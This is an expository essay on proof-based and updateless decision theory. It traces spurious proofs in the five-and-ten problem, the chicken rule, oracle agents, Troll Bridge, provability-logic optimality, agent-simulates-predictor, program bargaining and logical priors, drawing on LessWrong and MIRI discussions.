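The agent returns 2 and receives 5, although returning 1 would seem to earn 10 given that PA is consistent. PA also proves that agent()==1 implies world()==0. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent would return 1 and receive 0. If PA proved that returning 1 leads to 10, it would therefore prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's result it can do only if it is inconsistent. So the agent returns 1 only if PA is inconsistent, and in that case world() returns 0.

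This reasoning can be formalized in PA, but PA can't prove agent()!=1, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. A filter that looked for a proof that the agent doesn't take the action would therefore not reject this implication.

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the problem. In the general pattern that *Embedded Agency* describes, the agent wrongly rates an action as bad, avoids it, and so may never receive the feedback that would correct the rating. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same problem in agents that take their probabilities from an imaginary betting market on mathematical statements. A trader in that market can keep the agent away from an action round after round without losing money.

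### Why substitution is immune

An agent that uses substitution values action 2 in the five-and-ten problem by writing 2 in place of the call and running the changed program, which returns 10. "The changed program returns 10" is true unconditionally, whatever the agent actually chooses, even if the agent has already proved that it will itself return 1. A long computation in the "else" branch would slow the run but wouldn't give the agent a misleading shortcut.

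Benson-Tilsen remarked that a proof-searching agent could work in a similar way, by proving what the world program yields when each possible policy replaces the agent. It would value every policy correctly as long as the world depends only on the action. He set this option aside because he wanted to study agents that can recognise other copies of themselves by deduction. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* later proposed a method close to this one, in which the agent considers modified copies of itself that each immediately take a fixed action, and picks the action of a copy that provably has the highest expected utility.

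In the comments on Slepnev's March 2012 post, Dmytry also argued for treating the agent's output as a variable and withholding the source code from the agent. Slepnev objected that the agent needs its code to recognise statements about agent(). Dmytry answered that Newcomb's problem already refers to the player as "you", so the player doesn't have to search for itself. If a problem contained a disguised copy of the agent, the agent could first use a prover to replace the copy with the symbol agent(), then solve the problem without looking at its own code again.

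Dmytry's suggestion would work for world2(), the version of Newcomb's problem with a separately written predictor, once the agent has proved that agent2()==agent(). But the step that looks for copies can now go wrong. If the prover can establish that agent() returns 1, then every program that returns 1 is provably equal to agent(), including a predictor whose only line is `return 1`. The agent would replace that predictor too, and would wrongly conclude that it controls a program that returns 1 whatever the agent does.

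## Repairs from 2011 and 2012, and how far they hold

Most of the spurious proofs found so far start by proving that the agent won't take some action. In April 2011 Nesov formulated a rule against this, which he later quoted below *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Under this rule, if the agent proves that it won't take an action, it takes that action at once, which makes the proof's conclusion false.

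LessWrong members call this the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Slepnev's 2010 agent got similar protection by searching every proof up to a fixed length. An agent with the chicken rule instead looks directly for refutations before it compares any payoffs.

### An agent with a halting oracle

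Nesov wasn't sure that anyone had published a proof using the chicken rule before December 2011. That month Slepnev sent the mailing list a thought experiment about an agent with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the rule gave a much nicer result there. Slepnev published the combination a few days later.

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any program will ever stop, which no computer can do for all programs. The agent uses the oracle only to find out what PA proves. To check a statement S, the agent asks the oracle whether a program that searches through all PA proofs, and stops if it finds a proof of S, will ever stop. The oracle answers yes exactly when PA proves S, however long the proof is.

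With this oracle, agent() works as follows:

1. For each action a, ask whether PA proves agent()!=a. If it does, return a immediately.
2. For each action a, find a number u such that PA proves "agent()==a implies world()==u". If some action has no such number, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest number.

If PA is sound, no spurious utility can get into step 2:

1. Suppose PA refutes at least one action.
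2. The agent then returns the first refuted action it comes to in step 1 of its algorithm.
3. PA has therefore proved that the agent won't take an action that it does take.
4. A sound theory proves no falsehoods, so PA refutes no action, and the first step of the algorithm never returns anything.
5. If PA proved two different utilities for the same action, they would together refute that action.
6. Each action therefore has at most one provable utility.

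In the five-and-ten problem, PA can prove from the code of world() that action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10. It proves no other utility for either action, so the agent returns 2 and gets 10. The order in which the agent looks for utilities no longer matters, because there is only one to find for each action.

The Löbian argument that misled the earlier agent also fails. It needed PA to prove "if agent()!=2 is provable, then agent()!=2". With the chicken rule, a proof of agent()!=2 makes the agent return 2, unless it has already returned another refuted action.

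In the first version of the argument, Slepnev claimed that PA would be inconsistent if the agent took an action that PA had proved the agent would not take. A reader corrected "inconsistent" to "unsound". PA would have proved something false, but it would be inconsistent only if it also proved that the agent takes the action.

The same reader had first doubted that a halting oracle can answer questions about programs that themselves call the oracle. Slepnev replied that the agent asks only whether a search through proofs halts, and that this search never calls the oracle. The proofs do concern agent(), which calls it, but Slepnev thought PA needed very few assumptions about the oracle, perhaps only that it always gives the same answer to the same question.

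The oracle removes the limit on proof length, which Slepnev had called a magic constant, and allows a good decision to be defined as taking the action that PA proves is best, if there is one. But the agent gives up whenever there is an action whose utility PA can't determine. Slepnev hoped that the worlds where this doesn't happen would roughly match the "fair" problems, in which only the agent's action determines its utility, but he had no strong argument for this. A reader suggested counting an unknown utility as zero. Slepnev agreed that this would work, but he didn't want to call it optimal where some actions have no provable utility.

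The third step also assumes that the agent can tell which of two utilities is higher. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, a post from January 2012, points out that this works for rational numbers but can fail for real numbers, because even with the oracle, no general procedure can compare two real numbers.

### Alternatives to the chicken rule

One reader of Slepnev's December post proposed dropping the first step and having the agent take the best action that PA hadn't refuted. Nesov objected that if PA proved that the agent takes some action, it would also refute every other action, and the agent would take the remaining one whatever its payoff. He called this fatalist, because the agent would ask what it is going to do under the laws of nature instead of what it should do.

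Another reader wanted to use chance. If the agent occasionally acted at random, no action would be impossible, and the agent could calculate what usually follows from each. The difficulty is that the agent and its predictor, or two copies of the agent, would have to act at random together. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent normally takes both boxes, but the choice and the prediction each have an independent 1 percent chance of coming from a fair coin instead. The prediction is then "one box" with probability 0.005, whatever the agent chooses:

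| Source of the random choices | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Shared | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

With independent randomness, the agent still takes both boxes. Slepnev thought shared randomness was unrealistic in problems such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reader replied that the randomness would exist only in the agent's calculations, so the agent could assume anything about it. But the agent has to recognise two programs as copies before it can assume that they share a random choice.

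A proposal from 2013 replaced exact utilities with lower bounds. The agent would look through all theorems of the form "agent()==a implies world()>=u", return the action with the highest u, and report an error if there was no highest. This agent always reports an error. Suppose PA proves that it does. Then PA refutes "agent()==a" for every action a, and so proves every lower bound for each action. There is then no highest u, and the agent does report an error. PA can formalize this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent reports an error.

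A similar argument explains why the chicken rule is hard to avoid. Suppose an agent's code ensures that it never takes action a if PA proves agent()!=a. This property is provable from the code, so PA proves "if agent()!=a is provable, then agent()!=a". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves agent()!=a, so the agent never takes a, even in a world where a yields far more utility than any other action.

### Agents as formulas of arithmetic

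In February 2012 Nisan rewrote Slepnev's model without programs. His agent is a formula of PA that defines whether the agent takes action C or D in a given world. If PA proves that the agent takes one action, the agent takes the other. Otherwise it takes C if PA proves that C is better, and D if not. Gödel's method of constructing self-referring sentences allows the definition to mention the agent's own formula.

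Nisan wrote out the proofs in full and showed that the agent never plays chicken as long as PA remains consistent after one adds the axiom "PA is consistent". This is a weaker assumption than soundness. A comment below Slepnev's post shows where it comes from. Suppose the agent checks action a first and action b second:

1. If PA refutes a, the agent returns a. PA can verify this, so it also proves agent()==a and is inconsistent.
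2. Suppose instead that PA refutes b. PA can verify that it refutes b, and that the agent must then return b unless PA has refuted a.
3. Since PA also proves that the agent doesn't return b, it concludes that it has refuted a.
4. By line 1, PA therefore proves that it is inconsistent, which contradicts the added axiom.

Nisan's agent treats the actions C and D differently, so he checked that it cooperates with a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma whichever action stands for cooperation. He left open how to extend the definition to more than two actions, real-valued payoffs and agents that a computer could run.

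### Protecting a search of limited length

A real program has no oracle and must stop searching at some point. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, showed how such a program could use the chicken rule. He started from the standard proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. If such a universal predictor existed, an agent could run it on the agent's own code and do the opposite of what it predicted. Nesov called this a diagonal step. The chicken rule uses the same step, with the agent's own theorem prover as the predictor.

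The agent doesn't have to remain unpredictable forever. It needs only to avoid finding a proof of its decision before it acts. Suppose the programmer knows that the intended proofs for Newcomb's problem, which yield 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for both, have at most L symbols. The agent looks for utilities in proofs up to that length, but first checks for refutations up to a longer limit M:

1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of at most L symbols that taking one box yields 0.
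2. The intended proof that taking one box yields 1,000,000 also has at most L symbols.
3. Joining the two gives a refutation of taking one box that is only slightly longer than 2L.
4. If M is large enough to include this refutation, the agent finds it and takes one box, so PA has proved a falsehood.
5. A sound PA therefore gives the agent no such proof.

A check that stopped at L could miss the refutation, because the refutation contains both proofs.

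The programmer has to know L in advance. The commenter endoself pointed out that M is part of the agent's code, so a larger M could also lengthen the proofs about the agent, and the programmer might never find an M that is large enough. Nesov accepted that this could happen. The method needs an upper bound on L that still holds after the programmer has chosen M. Newcomb's problem has such a bound because the intended proofs don't depend on the code inside agent().

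Nesov wanted the agent to be unable to predict its decision only until it supposes what it will do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent shouldn't be able to prove that it cooperates, but it needs to prove that if it cooperates, its opponent does too. He suggested that controlling an event might mean being unable to predict it outright but able to predict it from an assumption about one's own decision.

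### Choosing the limit after the search

Later in March 2012, Slepnev published *A model of UDT without proof limits*, in which the agent sets the length of the check itself:

1. Go through proofs in order of length until at least one utility has turned up for every action.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof used. Search for refutations up to a much larger length, such as 10^L. If one turns up, take the refuted action.
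3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest utility.

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose that the first step finds a spurious proof that action 2 yields 0. That proof has to contain the statement it proves, so L is probably larger than the length of the code of world(). The intended proof that action 2 yields 10 only traces this short code, so it fits easily within 10^L. Together, the two proofs refute action 2. The second step then finds the refutation and returns 2, which is impossible if PA is sound. The agent therefore finds only the intended utilities and takes the 10 dollars.

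One reader asked why the limit has to grow so fast, and whether L+1 would be enough. L+1 is enough if the spurious proof first refutes the action and then derives the false utility, because the refutation is then shorter than L. Slepnev agreed that L+1 should work in practice, and said he had chosen a fast-growing limit mainly for reassurance and because it made the agent easier to reason about.

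Nesov gave a stronger reason for the gap. If one proof of a utility has L symbols and a conflicting one has L+10, the shorter one is hardly more natural. If the check has a limit of 10^L, any conflicting proof must be vastly longer, because one within the limit would refute the action and trigger the chicken rule.

The larger limit also helps against misleading implications that don't begin with a refutation, such as the one in *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*. If the intended proof fits within 10^L, it conflicts with the misleading one, and together they yield a refutation. Slepnev conceded that his agent would fail if spurious proofs were exponentially shorter than the intended ones, though he hadn't found a problem where this happens.

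The counterexample has a variant with a gap of that size, in which the agent searches only proofs up to length n. The misleading implication has a proof whose length grows with the logarithm of n, while any proof of the intuitive implication is longer than n. This agent differs from Slepnev's, so the variant doesn't show that his fails, but it makes proof length a less convincing sign that an implication is natural.

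Slepnev's correctness argument also depends on how the world program is written. Replacing it with another program that returns the same value can break the argument. He accepted this, because two programs that return the same number can still pose different decision problems.

The new agent needs neither an oracle nor a limit chosen in advance, but it is no more practical than the 2010 version. If L is only 100, the check covers texts of up to 10^100 symbols. If some action has no provable utility, the first step never ends, whereas the agent with the oracle would determine that no proof exists.

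### The order of the checks

Slepnev's oracle model doesn't specify the order in which the agent should check its actions for refutations. In March 2013 a LessWrong member, Karl, showed that the order can matter when two agents play against each other, even though the checks never find anything.

Two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: 5 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one defects, 6 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. Their programs are the same except that the first agent checks defection before cooperation and the second checks cooperation first.

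1. PA can't prove its own consistency, so whatever it proves must be compatible with the assumption that it is inconsistent.
2. An inconsistent PA would refute every action, so each agent would take the action it checks first. The first would defect and get 6, and the second would cooperate and get 0.
3. PA therefore can't prove any payoff except 6 for defection by the first agent, or any payoff except 0 for cooperation by the second.
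4. Suppose that the first agent finds a payoff for both of its actions. It then defects, because cooperation never pays more than 5. By soundness it gets 6, so the second agent must cooperate.
5. But the second agent cooperates only if 0 is the highest payoff it finds, and defection always pays at least 1. It therefore doesn't cooperate.
6. So the first agent can't find a payoff for both actions, and it gives up.

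Two agents that ran their checks in the same order would have cooperated. Slepnev replied that he had claimed success only for identical agents, and that updateless decision theory was essentially a theory for one player looking for exact copies of itself. One participant suggested that the agent could go through PA's theorems in order and take the first action it found refuted. Karl answered that this works if PA can prove that both agents would take the same action, but that the problem returns otherwise.

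This limits the result more than Slepnev's reply suggests. Programs that differ only in the order of two checks that never succeed are very similar, and a real-world agent could hardly count on its copies matching it more exactly than that.

### What the agent gives up

Benson-Tilsen objected that an agent with the chicken rule seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. He was also unsure whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. Since the rule never fires, the agent might see no use for it, yet deleting it would make the Löbian argument possible again.

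He also doubted that the rule extends to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to immediately take any action that has probability zero, but in the framework he considered, this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every positive fraction.

Evidence from outside the agent causes a further difficulty. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent facing the five-and-ten problem that pictures the number it will choose just before it chooses, and never at any other time. A brain scan can then show that it is about to choose 5. If the agent added this finding to its axioms, it could prove that it won't take the 10, and the chicken rule would make it take the 10. This good result would be luck, because if the scan had shown 10, the same rule would have made it take the 5. Slepnev's proof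 doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the agent's axioms are true, and the rule makes the scan's finding false.

### Troll Bridge

Even with sound axioms, the rule affects what the agent infers about actions it doesn't take. Abram Demski later described an example called Troll Bridge. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, meaning that the theory the agent reasons with is inconsistent. For an agent that uses PA, one version is:

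```
def world():
    if agent() == "cross":
        if PA is inconsistent:
            return -10
        else:
            return 10
    else:
        return 0
```

PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe and every program that crosses gets 10. But an agent with a halting oracle and the chicken rule stays where it is. Let it check crossing first, and let X be the statement "agent()=="cross" implies world()==-10":

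1. Suppose that X is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. If the agent had reached the last step of its algorithm, PA would have refuted neither action, so each would have only one provable utility. These would be −10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and the agent would have stayed.
3. The agent must therefore have crossed because of the chicken rule, after PA refuted crossing.
4. PA can verify that the rule then makes the agent cross. It therefore proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so it is inconsistent.
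5. The troll blows up the bridge, and world() returns −10.
6. So if X is provable, X is true. PA can follow all of these steps, and by Löb's theorem it proves X.

The agent compares −10 with 0 and stays. X is true because the agent doesn't cross. PA never refutes crossing, so the chicken rule works as intended, but the agent still forgoes 10.

The argument depends on PA proving that if the agent crosses, something must have gone wrong with its reasoning, since it would not cross otherwise. The earlier counterexample contains a similar step, from the agent's action to the success of its proof search. That post calls such reasoning "causally backwards", since the search causes the action. Substitution avoids the step because it replaces the call with "cross" and leaves the consistency of PA unchanged. An agent that can find out that PA is consistent would then cross.

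The agent also crosses if it reasons in PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, because PA+1 proves that crossing yields 10. But a troll could test the consistency of PA+1 instead, and the same argument would then stop this agent from crossing. Another axiom would solve that problem, but a troll could test the consistency of the new theory too, and so on without end.

### Optimality in provability logic

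From 2014 Fallenstein and others studied these agents in provability logic, where a symbol, usually a box, stands for "PA proves that". They described the agent and the world with formulas built from this symbol and ordinary logical connectives. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) is a tutorial that translates Slepnev's model into this language, starting with a world where one action yields a utility of 10 and the other 5. The translation makes it easier to prove exactly what an agent does, and in some cases a computer can work this out.

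The main agent in this work uses the search that Soares and Fallenstein described. It tries the outcomes from best to worst and returns a default action if the search finds nothing. That order makes a separate chicken rule unnecessary. *A different angle on UDT* presents the same search as a general procedure that takes descriptions of a world and an agent and looks for the agent's best strategy. Applying this procedure to its own description gives the updateless agent.

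Such an agent can still find spurious proofs, but they do no harm. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent may check taking the 10 first and return it immediately. PA can prove this, so it also proves that the agent won't take the 5, and hence that taking the 5 would yield 10, but the agent gets the best outcome anyway. In general, the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious implication.

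The optimality theorem for this agent assumes that the decision problem is fair, meaning that the outcome depends only on the agent's action and PA can prove this. For each fair problem, there is a number n such that the agent gets the best outcome available to any agent if it uses PA+n or any later theory in the series. Each theory in the series adds the axiom that the one before it is consistent.

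Troll Bridge meets the fairness assumption because the troll examines PA, not the agent. The theorem therefore applies, and PA+1 is strong enough. But the theorem lets the required strength depend on the problem, and for any given strength there is a troll that defeats the agent, so the theorem doesn't provide one agent that succeeds on every fair problem.

Fallenstein also described a world that falls outside the theorem. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10, unless PA proves that the agent won't take action 1, in which case it yields 0. Any program that returns 1 gets 10, because PA is sound and so never proves that the program won't return 1. But PA doesn't seem able to prove that the outcome depends only on the action. The agent that searches by outcome proves, by an argument like the one in Troll Bridge, that action 1 yields 0, so it takes action 2 and gets 5.

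Fallenstein worried that the agent gets no warning. If a world rewards action 1 when PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise, PA can't prove what either action leads to. The agent falls back on its default, and it is clear why it may do badly. In the world with the penalty, however, PA proves exactly one outcome for each action, and the agent correctly picks the better one. Its decision is optimal by a second standard, which depends only on whether the agent chose well according to the provable implications.

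The two standards also give different results on "evil" problems, in which an agent loses if it takes the same action as some fixed program and wins if it takes a different one. When the fixed program is the agent itself, the agent always loses, although a very simple program that takes the other action wins. The agent has therefore done badly compared with other programs, but it would still have lost had it chosen differently, because the fixed program's action would have changed too.

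The fairness assumption also excludes predictors that search for proofs about the agent. The researchers used a computer program to analyse a version of Newcomb's problem in which Omega fills the second box only if PA proves that the agent will take just that box. According to the program, the agent takes its default action. They had earlier reached a different answer on a whiteboard, and when they rechecked that proof they found a mistake.

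## Weak predictors, unequal players and unprovable consequences

A predictor that searches for proofs about the agent raises another problem when the agent can work out the prediction itself. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Drescher described such a case to the private mailing list in April 2010, and Slepnev made it public in May 2011. LessWrong members call it "agent simulates predictor". Drescher had distilled it from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Wei Dai and others had discussed.

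### When the agent can compute the prediction

Drescher's predictor knows which decision theory the agent uses and how much computing power the agent has, and it reasons from that instead of simulating the agent in detail. The agent can simulate the predictor completely. Once it has, it assigns the prediction a probability of 1, whatever action it supposes itself to take. Taking both boxes then looks $1,000 better, so the agent takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning without running the agent, so it leaves the second box empty.

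In Slepnev's formal version, the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. The agent is his 2010 program, which searches PA proofs up to a length M and takes the action with the highest utility found. The predictor has a much lower limit, N, but uses PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent. If the predictor leaves the second box empty whenever it has no proof that the agent takes one box, the programs are:

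```
def predictor():
    if PA+1 has a proof of "agent()==1" of length at most N:
        return 1
    else:
        return 2

def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if predictor() == 1 else 0
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The predictor checks a number of texts that grows exponentially with N. M is so large that the agent can still find a proof that traces this whole search. The predictor can then reason as follows:

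1. The agent will prove that the second box holds X dollars, for some definite X.
2. It will therefore prove that taking one box yields X and taking both yields X + 1,000.
3. If it still takes one box, it must also have found a theorem that taking one box yields some higher number.
4. Two different utilities for one action refute that action, so PA proves agent()!=1. But PA also proves agent()==1, by tracing the agent's run, and is therefore inconsistent.
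5. PA+1 rules this out, so the agent takes both boxes.

This argument doesn't trace either search, so its proof can be short enough for the predictor to find. Since PA+1 proves agent()==2 and is consistent, it doesn't prove agent()==1. The predictor returns 2, and the agent gets 1,000.

A program that only contains the line `return 1` gets 1,000,000, because the predictor can immediately prove what it does. Slepnev's agent also gets the million if M is low enough and N is high enough for the predictor to trace the agent's entire run. PA can then prove, without carrying out the trace, that if agent() returns 1, the predictor will find a proof of it. The agent therefore proves that taking one box yields 1,000,000. It can't prove that taking both yields 1,001,000, because it would then take both and receive that sum, which would mean the predictor had proved something false. If M is higher,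 the agent's run becomes too long for the predictor to trace, and this reasoning no longer works.

The repairs against spurious proofs don't help here. The agent computes the prediction and thereby proves that taking one box yields 0, without first proving that it won't take one box. The chicken rule therefore never applies.

Some readers objected to the problem itself. One thought it contradictory to say that the prediction matches the agent's decision and also stays the same whatever the agent decides. Both statements are true, but they describe different comparisons. A programmer who runs world() with different agents gets different predictions, whereas an agent that computes the prediction from inside finds only one. Another reader wanted to let predictors examine only the agent's strategy, not the decision theory that produces it. That would exclude the problem, but it wouldn't help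 an agent that meets a predictor that does examine its decision theory.

A third objection was that the extra axiom gives the predictor an unfair advantage. Without it, the predictor couldn't prove what the agent will do. The program above would still leave the box empty. But if a predictor filled the box when it found no proof, this agent would take both boxes and get 1,001,000. The two theories can't each have an axiom that the other is consistent, because each would then prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent.

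### Choosing before the calculation

The simplest answer is for the agent to reason less. Slepnev illustrated the difficulty with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player knows the other's source code, but only one has a halting oracle. That player can simulate the other, but then seems to have to avoid looking at the result. A low limit on proof length would keep an agent from computing the prediction, but also from finding long proofs that it needs in other worlds. The agent would have to know which calculations to avoid before doing them.

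Choosing a policy instead of an act doesn't help by itself, because the agent receives no observations in this problem. It can help if the agent treats the result of its own calculation as an observation. Before computing the prediction, the agent would choose among four policies:

| Policy | Prediction | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever the prediction | one box | one box | 1,000,000 |
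| Take both whatever the prediction | both | both | 1,000 |
| Do what the predictor predicts | one box | one box | 1,000,000 |
| Do the opposite | both | one box | 0 |

An agent that does what the predictor predicts gets the million for the same reason that Slepnev's programs prove they cooperate. Its code shows that if the predictor finds a proof of agent()==1, then agent() returns 1. If N is large enough, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that such a proof exists. An agent that does the opposite of the prediction would make any such proof false. The predictor therefore finds none and leaves the box empty, and the agent takes only that box.

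An agent that waits until it knows the prediction takes both boxes whatever the prediction is, and that policy is worth 1,000. It makes the same mistake as the player in counterfactual mugging who refuses to pay after the coin lands tails. To avoid this, the agent has to choose its policy using little enough calculation that the predictor can follow the choice.

Wei Dai proposed a theory of this kind, UDT2, on the mailing list in 2011, and quoted his description in a comment on *Functional Side Effects* in January 2014. The mathematical intuition module runs continuously and refines its probabilities. From time to time, the agent interrupts it to ask what would happen if the agent became some other program, and so chooses the next program to run instead of the next action. At an early interruption, the module might not yet have worked out the prediction, but might already assign a high probability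 to the predictor recognising a program that takes one box. Becoming that program then looks better than becoming one that takes both.

Wei Dai wrote that it wasn't entirely clear how to formulate UDT2 precisely. One difficulty is timing, since the agent might interrupt the module before it understands the problem or after it has worked out the prediction. UDT2 also needs probabilities for mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and in 2011 no one had a satisfactory way to calculate them.

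### Players with unequal payoffs

Drescher presented his puzzle as a version of a difficulty that also arises in games between several agents. Proof search has trouble with such games even when neither player can simulate the other. Two copies of Slepnev's 2010 agent cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma when world() calls the same agent() for both. In the discussion of *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev warned that even slightly unequal payoffs put the agents back at square one. Suppose that agents A and B receive:

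| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 8, B gets 9 | A gets −1, B gets 10 |
| A defects | A gets 9, B gets −1 | Both get 0 |

Each agent now maximises a different utility, so their programs are no longer identical. Before A can prove that cooperating yields 8, it has to prove that B will cooperate if A does. B chooses by comparing the utilities it has proved, so A would have to show that B finds no proof that defecting yields more, and B would have to show the same about A.

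A proof that their choices always match would be enough, since A would then find that cooperating yields 8 and defecting yields 0, and B would find 9 and 0. But Löb's theorem doesn't supply that proof for agents that maximise utility. Even to predict its own choice, A would have to assume that it won't find a better proof, and therefore that PA is consistent.

Slepnev also had a more general reason to doubt that a utility maximiser could play every game well. If such a program existed, one could let it play any game against itself and call the result fair, which would settle every bargaining problem, including those in which the players can't compensate each other with payments. Slepnev thought this extremely unlikely, judging from the literature on bargaining. When players can make such payments, the Shapley value already gives a unique answer: it pays each player what they add, on average,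 to the groups they could join.

Another participant in the discussion proposed a more modest agent, for games in which each player has two options. It would choose the option with the better guaranteed payoff unless it could prove that the other yielded more. The participant thought this would work in several well-known games without a built-in idea of fairness. Slepnev replied that anyone extending it to games with more options would have to tell the agent in advance which outcome to aim for.

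He gave the example of a game in which two programs that can read each other's code each name a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, both players get what they named. Otherwise both get nothing. The participant wanted an agent that plays well against itself and also maximises its payoff against an opponent with a fixed move. Such an agent would get these results:

| Opponent | Agent names | Agent gets | Opponent gets |
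|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| `return 9` | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The opponent therefore does better by submitting the one-line program. Slepnev wanted an equilibrium between algorithms, in which neither player gains by submitting a different program. The programs that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma by checking each other's source code have this property, but the proposed agent doesn't.

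The participant agreed that an equilibrium would be desirable but thought that taking 1 might still be right if the world program describes the whole universe. Suppose the agent finds the program that demands 9 lying around like a rock. If someone left it there because they predicted that the agent would give in, the agent's policy influences whether the program is there, and the agent shouldn't conclude that giving in is best. If nobody made such a prediction, demanding 5 leaves the agent with nothing. The participant couldn't formalise this argument and had doubts about its second half.

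Drescher's problem shows why a formal version would be difficult. An agent that can read `return 9` already knows what its opponent will do, just as the stronger agent knows the prediction. To take the first possibility into account, it would have to consider the program's origin before treating its output as fixed. The participant later gave up the proposed algorithm for another reason. Agents that leave their defaults only when they can prove that the alternative is better may be unable to reach an outcome in which just one of them leaves its default, even if both would prefer it.

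Slepnev considered fairness and enforcement to be separate problems. Proofs or matching source code can hold two programs to an agreement, but they don't determine which agreement the programs should make. In 1953 the mathematician John Nash had proposed choosing the agreement that maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without one. If both get nothing without an agreement on the 10 dollars, an equal split gives 5 × 5 = 25, while a split of 9 and 1 gives 9 × 1 = 9. Nash's solution therefore selects the equal split, but a player can still submit `return 9`. Slepnev later tried without success to turn the solution into a form of utility maximisation.

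People who still hoped for a single algorithm suggested that bargaining might become easier once agents could decide under uncertainty, without exact proofs of utility. Slepnev replied that others had already tried making games "fuzzy" and that it wasn't enough. He also suspected that some games have no definite answer because their descriptions leave out relevant facts. For example, in a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, the division depends on how much each player minds waiting for the money, which the 10-dollar game doesn't specify.

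These replies support Slepnev's distinction, but they don't rule out a single algorithm that handles both problems. They do show that knowing its own utility and the other player's code may not be enough for an agent to decide what agreement to seek.

### Assumptions in place of proofs

Exact theorems are scarce even for an agent on its own. Nesov was the commenter who proposed filling the gaps with unproved assumptions, each with a weight equal to one divided by its length. Consider the version of Newcomb's problem in which agent2() is the predictor, and suppose that the agent can't prove what agent2() returns. With three possible assumptions, it would calculate:

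| Assumption | Length in characters | Taking one box | Taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent2()==1 | 11 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| agent2()==2 | 11 | 0 | 1,000 |
| agent2()==agent() | 17 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Weighted average | | 622,222 | 378,778 |

The agent would correctly take one box. But Slepnev's counterexample, the assumption "false", has only five characters, so it gets more weight than any of these. The averages then depend on which absurd payoffs the search happens to find. Nesov accepted the objection but felt there must be a way around it.

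Excluding contradictions wouldn't be enough. One reader pointed out that the sum treats every assumption the agent hasn't explored as having zero probability, which can lead to choices arbitrarily far from the best ones. The weights would also change if a programmer gave agent2() a longer name, even though the programs would work as before.

Another approach is to assign probabilities to the implications themselves. But a function can give high probability only to true implications and still mislead the agent, as did a module that Slepnev called "evil". In a world that gave the agent 1000 for returning 1 and 5 for returning anything else, the module assigned 99 percent probability to the implication that returning 1 led to a payoff of 1.

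The cause is how logic defines an implication. Suppose the function gives agent()==1 a probability of only 1 percent. "agent()==1 implies world()==1" is false only when agent() returns 1 and world() returns something else, so its probability must be at least 99 percent. The same holds for "agent()==1 implies world()==1000" and for every other number. Calculating an expected utility requires the probabilities of the different payoffs to add up to 100 percent, but these add up to more.

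Conditional probabilities avoid this. The agent considers only the cases in which agent() returns 1 and estimates how often world() returns 1000 in them, instead of estimating the probability of the implication. A function that models the code correctly gives 100 percent, so the agent values action 1 at 1000 and action 2 at 5. But if agent()==1 has a probability of zero, the conditional probability is undefined. If the probability is tiny, a large error about those cases hardly affects the function's overall accuracy.

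### Probabilities for mathematical facts

Slepnev (2013), in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, calculated conditional probabilities from proofs. He had worked on the idea with Paul Christiano at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The method draws random PA proofs, with short ones more likely, and discards the invalid ones. For each action a, it keeps the proofs of "agent()==a implies world()==u" for some u. The share of these proofs with a particular u is the probability of that payoff given a.

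If PA is sound, it proves only the true payoff for the action the agent actually takes, so that payoff gets a probability of 1. For other actions, both spurious and natural proofs get weight. Slepnev expected the spurious ones to get little because many of them have to simulate the agent first, which makes them long. If each additional symbol halves a proof's chance of selection, a spurious proof that is 30 symbols longer than the natural one gets about a billionth of its weight. But spurious proofs can also be shorter than natural ones, in which case the method gives the wrong payoff more weight.

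Slepnev was mainly interested in a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether the billionth digit of pi is even. Omega asks for the 100 dollars if the digit is even and offers the 10,000 if it is odd. For a player who can't calculate the digit and considers both answers equally likely, paying is worth as much as in the original game. A more powerful player who finds that the digit is even sees only a loss and refuses. But if the weaker player designed the more powerful one, it would design a player that pays.

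But the more powerful player shouldn't always ignore its calculation. If someone offers it an ordinary bet on the digit, it should calculate the answer and win. Slepnev proposed an algorithm for both cases, which he called UDT1.5. It averages over two theories, PA plus the statement that the digit is even and PA plus the statement that it is odd. One of these theories is inconsistent, but the algorithm can still use proofs from it. As in UDT2, the agent then chooses a program to run instead of an answer. The best program for the bet calculates the digit, while the best one for the mugging pays regardless of the digit.

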